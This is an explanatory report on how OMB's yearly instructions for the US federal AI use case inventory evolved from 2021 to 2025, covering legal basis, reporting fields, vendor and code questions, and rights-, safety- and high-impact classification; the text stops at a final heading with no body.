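# OMB's Yearly Instructions for the US Federal AI Use Case Inventory and How the Required Data Fields Changed

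## Who decides what agencies must report about their AI, and what have the yearly instructions required?

The US federal AI use case inventory is a yearly public list of how federal agencies use artificial intelligence. Each agency compiles its own list and sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to federal agencies. Each agency also posts a public version on its website, and OMB then merges the public versions into one file, the consolidated inventory. The 2025 file has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to the trade publication Government Executive (2026).

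Each inventory entry describes one AI use case, which is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. The 2023 inventory included the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, according to the government technology news site FedScoop. Each entry is a row in the public file, and the columns hold the agency's answers to a fixed set of questions, or fields, including the use case's name, the responsible bureau, what the AI is for, what it produces and how far along it is.

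OMB decides what agencies must report about their AI through the instructions it issues for each reporting round. The public can learn from the inventory only what those instructions cover. In 2024, for instance, OMB asked how long agencies had waited for the developer tools they needed. It dropped the question in 2025, so the inventory does not show whether the waits have become shorter.

### The legal basis

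President Donald Trump created the inventory in his first term with Executive Order (EO) 13960 of December 3, 2020. The order's title is *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, and its section 5 gave the Federal Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), a body of the agencies' senior technology officials, 60 days to set the criteria, format and mechanisms for the inventory. Agencies then had 180 days to list their current and planned non-classified and non-sensitive use cases, and had to prepare a new list every year. They had to share each list with other agencies within 60 days of completing it, and with the public within 120 days. As part of the inventory, agencies also had to check the AI they already operated against the order and plan to correct or retire any that was inconsistent with it.

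Congress put the duty into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022. The act requires the director of OMB to have each agency maintain an inventory, share it with other agencies and make it public "in a manner determined by the Director". This gave OMB the authority that EO 13960 had given to the CIO Council, which became one of the bodies the director consults. The act also covers independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Reserve Board, which EO 13960 had left out.

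The act's inventory requirement lasts five years. That term ends in December 2027 if counted from enactment, or in February 2028 if counted from the end of the 60 days the director had to impose the requirement. If Congress lets it expire, EO 13960 would still bind most agencies, but not the independent regulators. The act also only encourages OMB to maintain a central public directory, so the consolidated inventory that most outside readers use is not legally required, although the agencies' own lists are.

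President Joe Biden added a mandate in October 2023 with EO 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) cites both the act and section 10.1(e) of the order as the source of the yearly duty, and relies on the order to supersede the CIO Council's earlier guidance. In March 2024, OMB's director at the time, Shalanda Young, issued memorandum M-24-10 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which told agencies to inventory each AI use case at least once a year, submit the list to OMB and post a public version. From 2024 on, agencies also had to identify uses that were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", meaning that the AI's output can significantly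 affect people's rights or safety.

Trump rescinded EO 14110 in January 2025 through EO 14148, according to GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress. The inventory requirement remained because the act and EO 13960 were still in force. In April 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought (2025), replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum still required agencies to inventory their AI use cases at least once a year, submit the inventory to OMB, and post a public version on their websites, with OMB issuing detailed instructions.

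One duty that lapsed was Young's requirement that agencies, including the Department of Defense, publish aggregate figures each year on the uses they did not have to list individually. Vought left it out of his inventory rules, and it does not appear in the 2025 instructions either.

### The instructions, year by year

The CIO Council issued the first instructions in 2021. If the Council had met the 60-day deadline in EO 13960, the public lists would have been due by the end of November 2021. According to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*, agencies began publishing them in June 2022.

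The council's next instructions date from January 2023, according to govCDOIQ's *Guidance for Creating Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases per EO 13960*, a summary by a group for government data officers. Agencies had to share their lists with one another on MAX, a portal open only to federal employees, and with the public on their own websites. Many agencies seem not to have understood these requirements. After FedScoop reported patchy compliance, an OMB spokesperson said that the full version belonged on MAX and the public version on the agency's site, and that an agency without any AI had to post a statement saying so. The published lists differed in content, format and method of collection, and some contained errors.

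OMB took over in 2024 and tried to fix this with a common form. According to FedScoop's *White House hopeful 'more maturity' of data collection will improve AI inventories*, its March 2024 draft proposed one form per use case and a public list in CSV, a plain table format that any spreadsheet program can open. OMB invited comments on the draft and completed the final text on August 14.

OMB's changes between the draft and final 2024 guidance mostly widened the inventory. FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024) compared the two versions and found that OMB had deleted two exclusions, one for AI that performs a standalone task a single time and one for unmodified commercial or free products for routine office work, such as word processors and map navigation. In the final version, OMB also defined a "planned" use, which the draft had left open,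 and allowed agencies to remove uses that no longer met the criteria for inclusion. Agencies had to complete the online form for each use case by December 16, 2024, and afterwards post the CSV file on their websites.

In M-24-10, Young announced that OMB would issue the inventory instructions through its "Integrated Data Collection process or an OMB-designated successor process". The Integrated Data Collection is older and much broader than the inventory. CIO Council material traces it to a 2013 OMB memorandum, under which agencies report on their information technology and update the figures every quarter. CIO Council's *Integrated Data Collection (IDC)* describes it as the reporting mechanism of OMB's Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, which resets the reporting fields each quarter. The 2024 inventory instructions direct agencies to a form on an OMB collection site but do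 not mention the Integrated Data Collection, so it is unclear whether the form belongs to it or to a successor process. This made little difference to agencies, because M-24-10 had specified only how OMB would issue its instructions. Vought dropped the phrase about the Integrated Data Collection from the inventory rule in 2025, but OMB kept using the same collection site.

OMB first circulated the 2025 instructions inside the government in a June 27 version, which FedScoop obtained and described as slimmer than the 2024 instructions. FedScoop reported that this version set deadlines of November 4 and December 2, the second for publication. The final text, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their lists to OMB and until January 28, 2026 to publish them. According to FedScoop (2026), the administration attributed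 the delay to the 43-day closure of much of the government after Congress failed to pass appropriations. The final text still requires agencies to update their public lists "after December 2, 2025", the old publication deadline, which falls before both new deadlines.

The 2025 instructions also split the inventory into individual and collective reporting. Agencies report most uses individually, but may collectively certify their uses of certain common commercial kinds of AI. For example, the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* has one list for 2024 and separate individual and consolidated lists for 2025.

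| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CIO Council | CIO Council (January 2023) | OMB (draft in March, final text on August 14, 2024) | OMB (internal version on June 27, 2025, final text later) |
| Main legal basis | EO 13960 | EO 13960; the act was one month old | The act, EO 14110, M-24-10 | The act, EO 13960, M-25-21 |
| Submission | Sharing among agencies; public list | Full list on MAX; public list on agency website | OMB online form for each use; public CSV | OMB online form; public CSV and list of common uses |
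| Deadline | 180 days after the instructions; publication within 120 days of completion | Yearly, with publication within 120 days of completion | December 16, 2024 | December 22, 2025 to OMB; January 28, 2026 to the public |
| Common commercial products | Outside the scope | Outside the scope | Inside | Inside, some reported collectively |
| Department of Defense | Exempt | Exempt | Aggregate figures only | Exempt |
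| Questions listed | – | – | 47 | 32 |
| Columns in OMB's public file | – | 10 | 62 | 36 |

No instructions for the 2026 inventory were publicly known as of December 5, 2026, but both the act and M-25-21 still require an inventory for that year. Agencies may already have instructions that haven't been made public. In 2025, they had OMB's internal version months before the final text, and outsiders knew of it only because FedScoop obtained a copy.

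### What agencies must list and what they may leave out

In both 2024 and 2025, OMB used the legal definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 and told agencies to include a use when in doubt. Under the 2024 instructions, a system can count as AI no matter how simple it is, but software that follows only rules written by people doesn't count. AI embedded in a larger system counts, as does AI that a contractor built or runs for the agency.

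The inventory has included planned uses from the start, but OMB has changed when a plan becomes reportable. For 2024, a planned use became reportable when an agency allocated money or other resources to it, or approved a formal plan to develop or buy the system. For 2025, OMB replaced "planned" with "pre-deployment", which covers uses in the development or acquisition stage. An approved project on which work has not begun clearly belonged in the 2024 inventory, but agencies could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs in the 2025 one.

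In 2024, agencies had to keep entries for AI uses they had stopped and mark them as no longer in use. The inventory would have become a permanent record of discontinued uses. Under the 2025 rule, agencies list a retired use in one more inventory and may then remove it, but they may never reuse its identification number. Anyone who wants the history of a discontinued system therefore has to keep the old inventory files.

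EO 13960 excluded all research and development. For 2024, OMB kept the exclusion but made two exceptions, one for research AI that already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals and one for research with an approved agreement to move into an agency's operations. In 2025, OMB narrowed the exclusion to basic and applied research and added a third exception for research meant to develop particular AI applications for the agency's own use. As written, this change brings projects into the inventory earlier, because they no longer need a transition agreement to be included.

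The inventory's largest gap is defense and intelligence. The act exempts the Department of Defense from the inventory and intelligence agencies from all its provisions. Other agencies leave out any AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category for computer systems used in intelligence, military and similar work. For 2024, M-24-10 still required the Department of Defense to publish totals. Since that requirement ended, the inventory has covered only civilian AI.

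Civilian agencies may also withhold an entry from the public if the law allows or requires it, particularly under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs public access to government records. The limits are nearly the same in both years. An agency may not withhold a use just because the public never deals with it, or to conceal inefficiency, violations of law or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. It may also remove each use's identification number and replace the individual contact with a general email address, so the public file may contain less information than OMB's.

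The 2024 instructions were stricter in one respect, because OMB required agencies to justify each use they could not share. The form included a question on whether to withhold the entry and, if so, why. OMB's 2025 list omits the request for a reason, so agencies still need a lawful ground for withholding a use but no longer have to state it in the questionnaire. The aggregate figures also disappeared that year, so outsiders cannot check how many uses civilian agencies withhold or on what grounds.

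### The size of the questionnaire

The 2024 instructions list 47 questions in three groups. Twelve apply to every use that an agency reports individually. Another 22 depend on the stage of development and cover dates, contracts, data, code, computing resources and similar matters. The last 13 apply only to uses that affect rights or safety. The 2025 instructions list 32 questions. Of these, 23 are general, though some depend on the stage or risk of the use. The other nine are for fully deployed uses that the agency classifies as "high-impact", a category that replaced the earlier rights and safety categories. These totals are upper limits. In 2024, for example, an agency could leave much of the form empty for a planned use that did not affect rights or safety.

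OMB cut more questions on some topics than on others. Seven of the questions it removed were about an agency's internal working conditions: whether staff had a data catalog, how long they waited for developer tools, how they obtained infrastructure and computing power, whether they received timely replies, and whether they reused existing tools or shared information with colleagues. The answers would have been more useful to officials looking for bottlenecks than to citizens who wanted to know what a system does.

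The public data files have more columns than the instructions have questions. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), a GitHub page, provides the consolidated files for 2023 and 2024 and a data dictionary, which defines each field. The 2023 file has 10 columns, the 2024 file 62 and the 2025 file 36. The 2024 and 2025 instructions list only 47 and 32 questions, mainly because follow-up answers have their own columns. In 2025, for example, a single question asks whether the agency bought or built the system and, if there is a vendor, the vendor's name, but the answers fill two columns. The 2024 instructions mark only three lines as combining a choice with a text or link, too few to explain the 15 extra columns, so the online form presumably contained follow-ups that the printed list did not show. Comparisons between years therefore have to count either questions or columns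 in both years. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of questions fell by about a third and the number of columns by about two fifths.

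## How did the questions on development stage, techniques, vendors, code and data change?

According to GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), the first instructions, the CIO Council's 2021 guidance, set a minimum of five items for each use: identifying information, a contact, a summary, the life cycle stage, and whether the agency could release the entry to the public. The minimum did not include techniques, vendors, code or data.

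In 2023 the council asked for more information than the ten-column public file contains. FedScoop's *Commerce discloses more AI use cases in updated inventory* lists four of the requirements: a unique identifier, the stage of production, whether the agency had contracted for the system, and whether the use was consistent with EO 13960. The guidance also required information about vendors and contractors, according to FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies’ AI use case disclosures*, but the consolidated file left it out. FedScoop does not mention any requirement on code or data.

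Agencies' own lists also don't show everything required in 2023. FedScoop reported that the Commerce Department added the identifiers that year but omitted the other three items. So a column missing from a 2023 file is weak evidence that the council never asked for that information.

### Development stage

In 2021, agencies had four options for describing a system's development stage: planned (not in production), in production for less than six months, in production for less than a year, and in production for more than a year. These options mixed up whether a system was in use with how long it had been in use. A system that had run for four months fit two of them. None suited a pilot or a system no longer in use, and "planned" covered everything from a newly approved idea to a system about to start work.

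GAO checked how agencies had coped with these options. It reviewed 23 large civilian agencies, of which 20 had reported a total of 1,241 uses for fiscal year 2022. GAO counted the answers on stage as follows:

| Answer | Entries |
|---|---|
| Planned | 516 |
| In production, less than six months | 48 |
| In production, less than a year | 57 |
| In production, more than a year | 123 |
| Unknown (no answer) | 346 |
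| Other (outside the official options) | 151 |

Two fifths of the entries therefore had no usable answer. Planned uses made up 69% of the entries with a valid answer but 42% of all entries. GAO wrote in its summary that most uses were in the planning phase, which is true only of the entries with a valid answer.

The 151 answers outside the official options came from nine agencies and included "research and design" and "exploratory". The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" for one use, referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The department's officials told GAO that the options did not accurately describe the stage of their uses and that the form had no "other" option. The form therefore caused at least some of the invalid answers.

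GAO found gaps or inaccuracies in 15 of the 20 inventories, and they were not limited to development stage. Thirteen agencies had left out required items. Nine had listed a total of 277 research and development uses, which the rules excluded. The US Agency for International Development called its research entries a staff oversight, while the State Department had included research projects because it expected them to move into use. Four agencies had listed some uses twice, and State later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories.

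By the time GAO published its review in December 2023, agencies were describing stage in terms of the system development life cycle, a common way of dividing an IT project into phases. The Treasury Department's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) has a "Production Stage" column with answers such as "Development and Acquisition". These phases describe unfinished projects better than "planned" did, but agencies worded them inconsistently. In the Interior Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory*, an undated list from before the 2024 round, the same phase appears as "Development and Acquisition" and "Acquisition/Development". One project is listed under two phases, another is "Completed", and several have no stage.

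In 2024, OMB turned the phases into a multiple-choice question with five answers: initiated, acquisition and/or development, implementation and assessment, operation and maintenance, and retired. It also asked for up to four dates: when the agency initiated the use, began acquisition or development, implemented it, and retired it. If the dates were complete, a reader could work out how long an agency took to get a system running and how long it kept the system.

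In 2025, OMB reduced the stages to four and defined each of them:

- *Pre-deployment* means that the use is in development or acquisition.
- *Pilot* means that the agency has deployed it in a limited test.
- *Deployed* means that the agency is actively authorizing or using it to support its work.
- *Retired* means that the use was in the previous year's inventory but that the agency has since stopped developing or using it.

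The pilot stage is an improvement because agencies no longer have to give a trial in one office the same label as a system in full operation. It also affects which risk questions an agency must answer, since those apply only to fully deployed uses. The other definitions leave some gaps. An agency can count a system as deployed once the system is authorized, even if few employees use it. A project that starts and fails between two inventories never appears, because agencies can mark a use as "retired" only if it was in the previous inventory.

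OMB also replaced the four dates with one, the date when the use became operational or its pilot began. A reader can still tell how old a running system is, but not how long it took to build. Unfinished projects have no start date, so one that has been stuck for three years looks the same as one that began last month. The date is also ambiguous for a system that has moved from pilot to full use, because OMB does not specify whether to keep the pilot's date or replace it.

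### Techniques

In the 2023 inventory, agencies described their techniques in their own words, and some of Interior's entries named specific methods. One Interior bureau tested a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to analyze images, for mapping seasonal wetlands. The US Geological Survey was working on "process-guided deep learning", which combines neural networks with knowledge of physical processes, to project stream temperatures. It also planned to calculate water-quality criteria for aluminum using multiple linear regression, a basic statistical method that many people would not call AI. Because the entry names the method, readers can question whether the project belongs in the inventory.

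However, descriptions like these are hard to count. A search for "neural network" would miss the stream-temperature project, even though deep learning uses neural networks. Other Interior Department entries include only "data-driven methods", and the entry for a study of rice farming and water quality doesn't list a technique.

OMB did not ask about techniques in 2024. Agencies had to describe each system's purpose and outputs, and some descriptions show that a system is, for example, a chatbot, but agencies did not have to say so. To count the 2024 uses that involved generative AI, which produces text, images or code, a researcher has to read the descriptions and guess at the unclear ones.

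The subject returned in 2025 as a multiple-choice field called "AI Classification". OMB's instructions name the field but don't list its options. A fixed list lets readers count types of AI across thousands of entries and compare agencies, which the free descriptions of 2023 did not. It also hides differences within a type, such as between a simple regression and a large neural network that both make predictions. Agencies apparently have to pick a single type, because OMB labels this field "Multiple Choice" and uses "Select all that apply" for others. If so, a system that reads scanned forms and then drafts replies must be listed under only one type.

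The fixed list is probably the better choice for an inventory of this size, since the descriptions of purpose and outputs can still include some technical detail. But a short text field next to the list would have preserved the names of the methods with little extra work.

### Vendors and contracts

The 2023 consolidated file drew complaints because it omitted vendors. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a contract number or company name would make the inventory more useful for financial and operational accountability. OMB asked for the contract number in 2024 and the company name in 2025, but never both in the same year.

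In 2024, agencies had to report whether a system was developed in-house or under contract. For contract work, they also had to give the Procurement Instrument Identifier, the unique number of a federal contract. Readers can look up this number in the government's public spending records to find the supplier, the amount and the dates. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* presented the links to contracts as a step towards transparency and reported that agencies had developed about half of the 2024 uses in-house. That share depends on how agencies understood the question, since an agency that built its own application around a company's model could reasonably have answered "in-house".

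The 2024 wording also did not fit finished products well, because an agency that buys a license has neither developed the system nor hired anyone to develop it. In 2025, OMB added purchase from a vendor as an option. It also asked for the vendor's name instead of the contract identifier. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* noted the second change in the June version of the instructions, and OMB kept it in the final text.

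The company name is easier for most people to use, because they can search one file for every AI use that agencies attribute to a company instead of looking up contracts one by one. But a large supplier may have hundreds of contracts with the same department, and the inventory does not show which of them paid for the AI.

OMB made the vendor name a free-text answer, so it is useful only if agencies write it clearly. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register on an outside website, contains entries such as "Not available", "Vendor proprietary" and "AI Service Provider". The same company can also appear under different names. A contract identifier avoids both problems when an agency enters it correctly.

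### Common commercial AI

When OMB brought common commercial products into the inventory in 2024, it also began asking whether each use relied solely on commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) or free AI products, FedScoop reported. COTS products are bought ready-made, not built for the agency. The question let readers separate everyday office software from systems that agencies had built or adapted, though a use that combined a commercial product with the agency's own code would not count as "solely" commercial.

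The change also brought trivial entries into the inventory. The health department's list, HHS (2024), has separate rows for news services such as Google News, route planning with Google Maps and Apple Maps, travel booking, and unlocking devices by facial recognition. A tool meant to improve public access to the department's appeals process also has a single row.

In 2025, OMB moved such uses to a separate list of 20 tasks, on which an agency certifies what it does across all its offices. All four of the HHS examples match tasks on the list. The rest are mostly office work:

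- scheduling meetings, tracking time, transcribing meetings and sorting email;
- editing images and managing social media posts;
- drafting documents, improving writing, summarizing reports, making charts and using AI tools in word processors;
- writing code, searching agency information, running cybersecurity controls and handling help-desk requests;
- identifying items in a storage room.

OMB said AI had become so common in commercial software that reporting every instance individually was impractical. Because the law requires agencies to report these uses, OMB asked for a yearly certification instead. Any use that an agency determines to be high-impact still needs its own entry.

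The list keeps map applications from crowding out more important systems, but it also covers substantial uses of AI, such as cybersecurity controls. "Generating code using AI" may mean one programmer with an assistant or a whole department that writes its software this way. For both tasks, the agency certifies only that it performs them, and the public does not learn the product, the number of users or the data involved.

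It also affects the size of the main inventory. OMB allows agencies to report these tasks collectively but does not forbid individual entries, so two agencies with the same software can have different numbers of entries. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, left the separate file out of their analysis of individual entries because the file describes each agency's practices in aggregate. General-purpose chatbots are especially hard to classify because employees can find their own uses for them, and FedScoop pointed out that it was unclear how the inventory would handle this.

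### Code and data

In 2024, OMB asked whether each project included custom-developed code, whether the agency had access to the code, and, if the code was open source, where the public could find it. The CIO Council reported that more than 40% of use cases included custom code and that much of this code was publicly available.

That year's answers to the question about access showed that agencies had no access to the source code of more than 100 systems that could affect people's rights or safety, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. Without the code, an agency depends more on the supplier to explain how a system works or why it failed. Varoon Mathur, who had coordinated the inventory at the White House, told Gizmodo that he worried about proprietary systems taking power away from agencies.

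In 2025, OMB dropped the question about whether agencies have access to a system's code but kept the questions on custom code and open-source links. The public can no longer check whether the number of systems without code access has risen or fallen. Open-source links do not provide this information, because an agency may have code that it does not publish.

In 2024, OMB asked agencies to describe only the agency-owned data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate a model. In 2025, it asked about any data used for those purposes, including data owned by vendors and other outside parties. This is an improvement in principle, but an agency that buys a finished product may not know what data its supplier used to train it.

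At the same time, OMB stopped asking whether documentation showed how suitable the training and evaluation data were for analysis or prediction. A description of a dataset can still show where it came from. OMB also added a link to the Federal Data Catalog, the government's public index of datasets, for data that the law requires agencies to publish as open data. Where there is a link, readers can examine the data directly, which is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about documentation. But much of the most sensitive data, such as medical or police records, will never have a link.

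The question on demographic variables stayed the same. Agencies select which of these variables, if any, the AI "explicitly" uses as model features, meaning inputs on which it bases its output. The wording does not cover other inputs that closely correlate with a demographic characteristic. OMB also asked in both years whether the use case involves personally identifiable information that the agency maintains.

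In 2024, OMB's follow-up question on privacy was whether an agency's senior privacy official had assessed the risks. In 2025, OMB instead required agencies to link to the privacy impact assessment if one was publicly available. This document describes how a system collects and handles personal information. Outsiders can read and challenge it, which they cannot do with a simple "yes". But if there is no link, they cannot tell whether the agency skipped the assessment, did not need one or kept it private.

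In both years, OMB asked whether the use had an authorization to operate, the formal security approval for running a government IT system. In 2025, it also asked for the name of the approved system, which readers can look for in privacy assessments and other public records.

In 2025, OMB dropped the questions on computing resources and other working conditions, along with two questions about services to the public. One covered compliance with federal standards for the quality of published information, and the other covered whether a use supported a High-Impact Service Provider, a government body that serves large numbers of people, such as the Social Security Administration. The CIO Council had counted more than 100 such uses in 2024. OMB also split the 2024 question about a use's purpose in two, so that agencies describe the problem they want to solve separately from the benefits they expect.

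### The fields by year

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development stage | Planned, or in production for under six months, under a year or over a year | Life-cycle phases, with inconsistent wording | Five life-cycle phases; up to four dates | Pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired; one date |
| Techniques | Not in the required minimum | Agencies' own words | No question | Fixed list |
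| Vendors | Not in the required minimum | Whether contracted; vendor or contractor information | In-house or under contract; contract identifier | Purchased, under contract or in-house; vendor name |
| Common commercial AI | Outside the scope | Outside the scope | Question on each entry | Agency-wide list of 20 tasks; individual entry if high-impact |
| Code and data | Not in the required minimum | No requirement mentioned by FedScoop | Custom code, code access, open-source link; agency-owned data, documentation, demographic variables, personal information, privacy review | Custom code, open-source link; any training data, demographic variables, personal information, links to privacy assessment and Federal Data Catalog |

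## How did agencies have to classify the impact of their AI, and what did the answer trigger?

The consolidated file for 2023 listed more than 700 uses but had no column for impact, so readers had to judge from the descriptions whether an entry was a routine office tool or a system that could affect someone's health or liberty. OMB began to change this late that year, when it published a draft of M-24-10 and asked the public what agencies should disclose in their inventories. Conrad Stosz, director of AI in the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said in FedScoop's *Inventories to be ‘more central part’ of understanding how agencies use AI* that agencies should be as open as possible about the risks of their AI and how they manage those risks. He also cautioned that OMB could not ask every question and had to set priorities to keep the answers accurate and useful.

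The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights in the digital age, wanted the inventory to become the central record of impact decisions. In its comments on the draft, CDT (2023) asked OMB to make agencies report in each entry whether they considered the use to affect rights or safety, and why. It also wanted each entry to show whether the agency had waived any safeguards and to direct readers to the impact assessment, which weighs a system's benefits and risks. CDT expected officials to make mistakes, citing a study in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged who an AI system might harm and what would cause the harm. It argued that publishing the reasons would let OMB and the public see how each agency interpreted the rules.

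### The 2024 procedure

In the final M-24-10, Young told agencies to check every current or planned use against two definitions. AI is rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, and the decision or action has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A use can meet both definitions. Young did not define "principal basis", and most of the later disagreement is about what the phrase means.

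Young also listed 28 categories of use, 14 for each definition, that OMB presumed to qualify. They included controlling traffic systems, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. The presumption was broader than the definitions because it covered any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, even if the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Agencies therefore had to examine some uses that would turn out not to qualify.

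Only the agency's Chief AI Officer could determine that a use in a presumed category did not meet either definition. The officer could not delegate this determination and had to base it on a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer also had to send OMB the reasons and evidence within 30 days, and to reconsider the determination if the conditions of use changed significantly.

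If a use qualified, the agency had until December 1, 2024 to apply OMB's minimum risk management practices or stop using the AI. Young set nine practices for both kinds of AI, including an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions and continuous monitoring. Rights-impacting AI had six more, including checking for discrimination and telling people when the AI contributed to a decision against them.

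Agencies that could not comply in time had two options:

- *Extension.* An agency could ask OMB for up to one more year. It had to apply by October 15, 2024, explain how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and present a plan for full compliance.
- *Waiver.* The Chief AI Officer could exempt a use from one or more practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risks to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

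OMB collected determinations, extension requests and waivers on forms separate from the inventory. By December 1, agencies also had to post their determinations and a summary of each waiver on their websites. The inventory entry had to include the classification CDT had wanted (rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither), but not the reason for it. An entry marked "neither" could be a spam filter or a face-matching system that the Chief AI Officer had determined was not rights-impacting or safety-impacting. To tell them apart, a reader had to match the inventory to the agency's separate list of determinations.

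### The 2025 procedure

In M-25-21, Vought merged the two categories into one. AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
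- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources.

Most of the definition of high-impact AI comes from the 2024 definitions, but it no longer includes harm to the environment. A single category is simpler to apply than the two used in 2024, when medical diagnosis was on the lists of both presumed rights-impacting and presumed safety-impacting uses.

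Vought cut the presumed categories from 28 to 15, partly by combining them. The new list omits some subjects, including election systems, industrial emissions, and the detection of emotions or student cheating. AI for these purposes can still be high-impact, because the list is not exhaustive, but an agency no longer has to overcome a presumption to decide that it isn't.

Vought also replaced "control or significantly influence" with "principal basis" in the presumption itself. Read literally, this makes the presumption almost circular, because an agency would have to accept that the AI is a principal basis for a decision before the presumption applied, and that is most of the test for high-impact AI. Vought seems to have meant something broader, since he notes elsewhere that AI can be part of a process in a presumed category without being a principal basis for the agency's decision, and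 he sets out a procedure for such cases.

Under this procedure, "an appropriate agency official" can decide that a use in a presumed category is not high-impact, and must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer may later overrule the decision. This moves the decision from one senior official to potentially many lower-ranking ones. Vought also does not require the risk assessment that Young had required. The Chief AI Officer has to give OMB the determination only on request, although the memorandum's table of deadlines has agencies report determinations to OMB every year.

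The 2025 inventory has an answer for these cases, "presumed high-impact but not high-impact". This improves on "neither" because readers can see which uses an agency has taken out of a presumed category. M-25-21 requires a written justification only in these cases. An agency that considers a use outside all 15 categories does not have to explain why, even if the use closely resembles one of them.

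Vought also requires agencies to publish a summary of every determination and waiver, with the justification, by April 3, 2026, a year after the memorandum. In its 2025 instructions, however, OMB repeated that deadline only for waivers and gave no procedure for publishing determinations. An agency that withholds uses from its public inventory must still publish how many of them have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each.

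The grounds for a waiver are the same as in 2024, and the Chief AI Officer still cannot delegate the decision. Vought did not provide for extensions. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had implemented the minimum practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

### The risk questions

In 2025, OMB kept some form of seven of the 13 risk questions from its 2024 instructions, dropped the other six and added two, for a total of nine.

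| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whether the agency has conducted one | Whether the agency has completed one |
| Testing | In operational or real-world environments | Before deployment |
| Risks | Key risks and how the agency identified them | Potential impacts and how the agency identified them |
| Independent check | Evaluation | Review |
| Monitoring | Performance and changes in the impact on rights or safety | Performance, security, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
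| Consultation | Groups that the AI affects | End users and the public |
| Appeals | Fallback and escalation process | Appeal process |
| Extension request | Asked | Dropped |
| Action without human involvement | Asked | Dropped |
| Notice to people who interact with the AI | Asked | Dropped |
| Adverse influence on specific people or groups | Asked | Dropped |
| Disparities between demographic groups | Asked | Dropped |
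| Opting out in favor of a human | Asked | Dropped |
| Operator training | Not asked | Added |
| Fail-safe to limit harm | Not asked | Added |

The new list follows the new policy closely. Vought reduced the minimum practices to seven, and each has a question. The other two questions cover parts of the impact assessment. The extension question had become pointless. The minimum practices no longer included notice, opt-outs or the specific duty to test for disparities, although an impact assessment must still address risks such as unlawful discrimination. Young had also required operator training and fail-safes, but OMB had not asked about them in 2024.

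Two of the dropped questions, on adverse influence and on action without human involvement, were about the AI's role in a decision. Without them, readers know less about how much power a high-impact system has. The question on human involvement would have remained relevant, because Vought still requires human oversight of these systems.

Some of the new wording is also easier to satisfy. An agency can test a system before deployment without reproducing the conditions in which people will use it. The "end users" it consults may be its own employees if the people whose applications or benefits are at stake never use the system.

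The larger change was that only fully deployed uses had to answer in 2025. The 2024 instructions had no stated limit by stage of development. The new limit matches an exemption in M-25-21 for pilots, which do not have to follow the minimum practices if four conditions hold:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
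- Where possible, people who interact with the AI can choose whether to take part.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

A good reason to exempt pilots is that agencies need trials to find out whether a system works. But a pilot can affect real people, and the inventory does not show whether it meets the four conditions. Young had exempted AI being evaluated for purchase and AI in controlled tests, but generally not AI in real-world use.

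A "no" on whether an agency had completed an impact assessment means different things in the two inventories because of when the answers were due. In 2024, agencies answered two weeks after the deadline for the minimum practices, so an agency without an assessment needed an extension or a waiver. In 2025, answers were due more than three months before the deadline, so an agency could answer "no" without breaking any rule. OMB told agencies to update their public inventories as they came into compliance.

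### The arguments over the shorter form

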